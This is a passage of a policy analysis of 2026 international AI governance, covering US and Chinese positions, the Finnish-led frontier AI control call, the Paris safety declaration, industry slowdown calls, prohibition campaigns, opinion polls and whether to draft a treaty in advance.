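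American chip policy follows the same pattern. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In the television interview after the summit, Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. The United States is restricting access to chips to stay ahead, whereas a shutdown treaty would restrict it to hold everyone back. American actions amount to a light form of governing up at home, with talks but no shared rules abroad.

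### China's proposals

Trump and Xi differ on international cooperation over AI, but much less on whether development should continue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents their positions as contrasting approaches. Xi called for human control of AI, but almost every developer already professes that aim. In Shenzhen he also called AI an engine of growth and urged the region's governments to encourage its use in industry.

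Foreign Minister Wang Yi has been a little more specific. He said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In October he proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports.

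In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang made China's main institutional proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization that China would like to host in Shanghai. Its stated purposes include coordinating rules and helping developing countries share in the technology. The proposal fits the managed development model, since it emphasizes access more than danger and does not include a cap on training. China would also give up less than the United States under most limits on frontier models, which makes it easier for China to be open to rules.

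The views aisafetychina collected from Chinese scholars in May show what kind of agreement might be acceptable, though they are not official policy. Xiao called a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and turn it into detailed procedures, but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

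Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would exchange evaluation methods and incident reports on equal terms, but would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. The existing institutes have been writing guidance without China for two years, so if they offered Beijing a finished standard, even a good one, it would meet this objection.

### The other governments

In September a group of mostly smaller powers went further than either Washington or Beijing. Its statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, with Norway and Finland at the head. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and other governments could still add their names. The statement makes three requests:

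- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

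This is an ambitious form of governing up. Mandatory testing would go beyond what most of the signatories' own laws require, and the proposed institution would give capability thresholds an international role they currently lack. But when a model crossed a threshold, the institution would only convene states, and the text gives it no power to stop the model. The signatories also asked UN members only to explore the idea.

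The list of signatories is also a problem because the United States and China were not on it. Of the ten members of the institutes' network, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore had signed the version on the Finnish president's website. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea had not. The signatories included Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which have sizeable AI industries, but few signatories could test a frontier model without help from a country that had not signed.

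The call appeared at the start of a busy week at the UN General Assembly, which Aguirre (2026) summarises in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict controls. The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were unravelling, with the Hugging Face break-in as a recent example. Secretary-General António Guterres, in a farewell address, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls. "Pacing" suggests that governments should influence how fast development goes, which is more than testing alone can do, though the term doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed.

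Some ministers and UN officials asked that month for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, not on the training of frontier models. Aguirre's institute reports that they wanted negotiations to start in November.

France took the lead again in November, when heads of government and company executives signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would address a weakness, since institutes can't easily compare scores they obtained in different ways.

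Only six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The September call was less demanding and had more than three times as many supporters, much as Barrett's work on broad and narrow treaties would predict. The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. In the EU those standards are law, but in a country whose authorities have set none, a company could keep the promise without changing anything.

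So far, only the European Union has backed managed development with binding rules. The Commission can already inspect a model or withdraw it from the market, and signing the September call added little to that power. The AI Act does not cap training, and member states have not asked for a cap.

### Companies and the people who work for them

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a halt. Governments would need that ability under a shutdown treaty and would also find it useful under managed development, so a signatory could favour either model.

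In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Their companies had spent years competing to build larger models, so this change weakens the argument that no developer would ever accept a limit. But support for a slowdown does not imply support for a halt, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

The executives' detailed requests were also more modest than the headlines. On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). By Aguirre's account, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These are all govern-up measures. Scher and colleagues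 would recognise the danger the executives described but consider these remedies inadequate.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and six other companies then signed the Paris declaration. The first list of signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. A company can leave the declaration at any time, but its public promise to publish results in a standard format is easy to check. That promise is firmer than the September statements, which set no date or speed that anyone could hold the companies to.

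Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry shaping rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic can afford audits and evaluators that a new company can't, so it could gain from rules that make frontier development expensive.

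The charge that the plan is meant to keep out competitors is hard to apply to the plan as a whole. Its strictest parts, the waiting period and the government's power to block a training run, would affect the leading developers first, including Anthropic. A company with only that aim could have asked for much less. The suspicion is more reasonable about details, such as who qualifies as an evaluator or where a threshold lies, because companies know these matters better than legislators do. Opponents of regulation are open to the same suspicion, since a company that expects to win an unregulated race has just as much to gain from having no rules. Governments can judge a proposal by what it would require without first deciding why someone made it.

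### The campaigns for a prohibition

Almost all organised support for the shutdown model comes from outside government. Andrea Miotti, who drafted one of the first compute-cap treaties, runs ControlAI, which asks legislators to oppose the development of superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign.

A considerable number of British parliamentarians have signed a statement warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asking the British government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement does not call for a shutdown treaty, and a member could sign it and be satisfied with strict licensing. The Statement on Superintelligence specifies no cap, so signing it does not imply support for such a treaty either. Campaigners gain signatures by leaving out the provisions people would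 disagree on, and the MIRI draft consists largely of those provisions.

The Future of Life Institute's response to the September week combines the two models. Aguirre wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Companies would need licences for everything else, executives would face criminal liability for serious harm, and countries would close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) responds to the leaders' call by making the same demand of the companies.

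Aguirre's licences would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it, so the programme's severity depends on what a regulator accepts as a guarantee. Frontier development could continue if good test results from smaller models were enough, but requiring proof would amount to a halt, as Miotti and Wasil's rule would. Each country would also act immediately by itself under the proposal, which avoids the delay of negotiating a treaty but provides no way to deal with a country that refuses.

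### What the polls measure

Polls regularly find majorities for strong restrictions, but how large the majority is depends on what the question offers.

| Poll | Sample and date | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release | 87% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | The same people | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
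| Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project | About 3,100 American adults, April and May 2025 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, September and October 2025 | No superhuman AI until developers prove it safe and controllable, or none at all | 64% |

The British poll best shows the effect of wording because the same people answered both questions. Support was 27 percentage points lower for outlawing development than for requiring proof of safety. Yet the proof requirement could be the stricter rule in practice. Developers can't currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that applied the requirement literally would stop them from releasing any frontier model, including ones well short of human intelligence. Respondents probably had something like a car safety test in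 mind.

The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is safe. The first group would need a permanent ban, while the second could accept a licensing system or a treaty with a condition for relaxing it. The figure is good evidence that the public opposed the way companies were developing AI at the time, which only 5% of respondents supported, but weaker evidence of support for any particular alternative.

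Gallup's question is fairer in one respect, because it includes a tradeoff. Most Americans accepted slower development in return for rules. But about four in five people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These answers are compatible only if rivals slow down too, which suggests that many Americans could support an international agreement if they trusted its verification.

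None of these questions described a register of chips, foreign inspectors in American data centres, a ban on publishing research or air strikes on a country that cheats. Support for a shutdown treaty would probably be lower if the questions listed those features, and higher if they instead described a catastrophe in detail. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also campaign on the subject, which is a reason to read their questions closely but not to ignore the answers. All three polls predate the break-ins of 2026, so they can't show how those events changed opinion.

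### Whether to write the treaty before leaders want it

No government has yet proposed a halt, despite public support for one, and people who want a halt disagree about what to do in the meantime. Leicht argues that institutions designed before politicians are ready for them will fail, because their designers treat AI as a technical matter and build something that suits a few specialists. Once national leaders understand how much power and money is involved, Leicht expects them to ignore the institution or dismantle it.

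Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House also think that current politics won't support serious rules, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that governments should have treaty texts ready for the next crisis. If governments start drafting only after the crisis, interest might fade before they finish.

The year's events offer some support to each side. For Leicht, the important fact is how little the two leading powers agreed to in three summits. The results that survived were those that neither leader had to change policy to accept, and the most technical item, an exchange of testing methods, has produced nothing so far. The institutes had spent years preparing such methods and their work was available, but neither president needed it.

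The Hugging Face break-in supports Chatham House's argument in a small way. OpenAI confirmed the break-in in July, and by late September more than 20 governments had published a common position. The Paris signatories could move quickly partly because they had earlier work to build on. Their declaration refers to the companies' promises at Seoul, the G7's Hiroshima process and the institutes' network. But the break-in was a minor crisis compared with Chernobyl or the financial crash of 2008, and the response was correspondingly mild.

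Earlier efforts to negotiate treaties had equally mixed results. The Baruch Plan was ready within a year of Hiroshima but still failed, so a prepared text doesn't help if a country that has to sign it won't accept its terms. The Vienna Convention was more successful because it laid the groundwork for the limits in the Montreal Protocol.

Part of the disagreement disappears if drafting a treaty is treated separately from creating an institution. An institution needs members, money and staff, and a new government can abolish it or give it a harmless purpose. A draft costs little and needs no continuing budget, so even if Leicht is right about institutions, an unused draft would waste at most the work of a small team.

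A draft treaty can go out of date because better algorithms weaken any fixed cap. Drafters could leave the numbers blank and settle the parts that change slowly, such as how inspectors enter a data centre, what they may record, and who decides when two governments disagree. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want similar preparation on the technical side. Verification equipment takes years to develop, so a government that waited for a crisis could sign the treaty but couldn't check whether anyone obeyed it.

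Preparation of this kind doesn't make leaders more willing to use it. Their willingness depends more on the relationship between Washington and Beijing than on the quality of any draft. The Miami summit offers a modest opportunity, since Trump and Xi could still deliver the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected in November.
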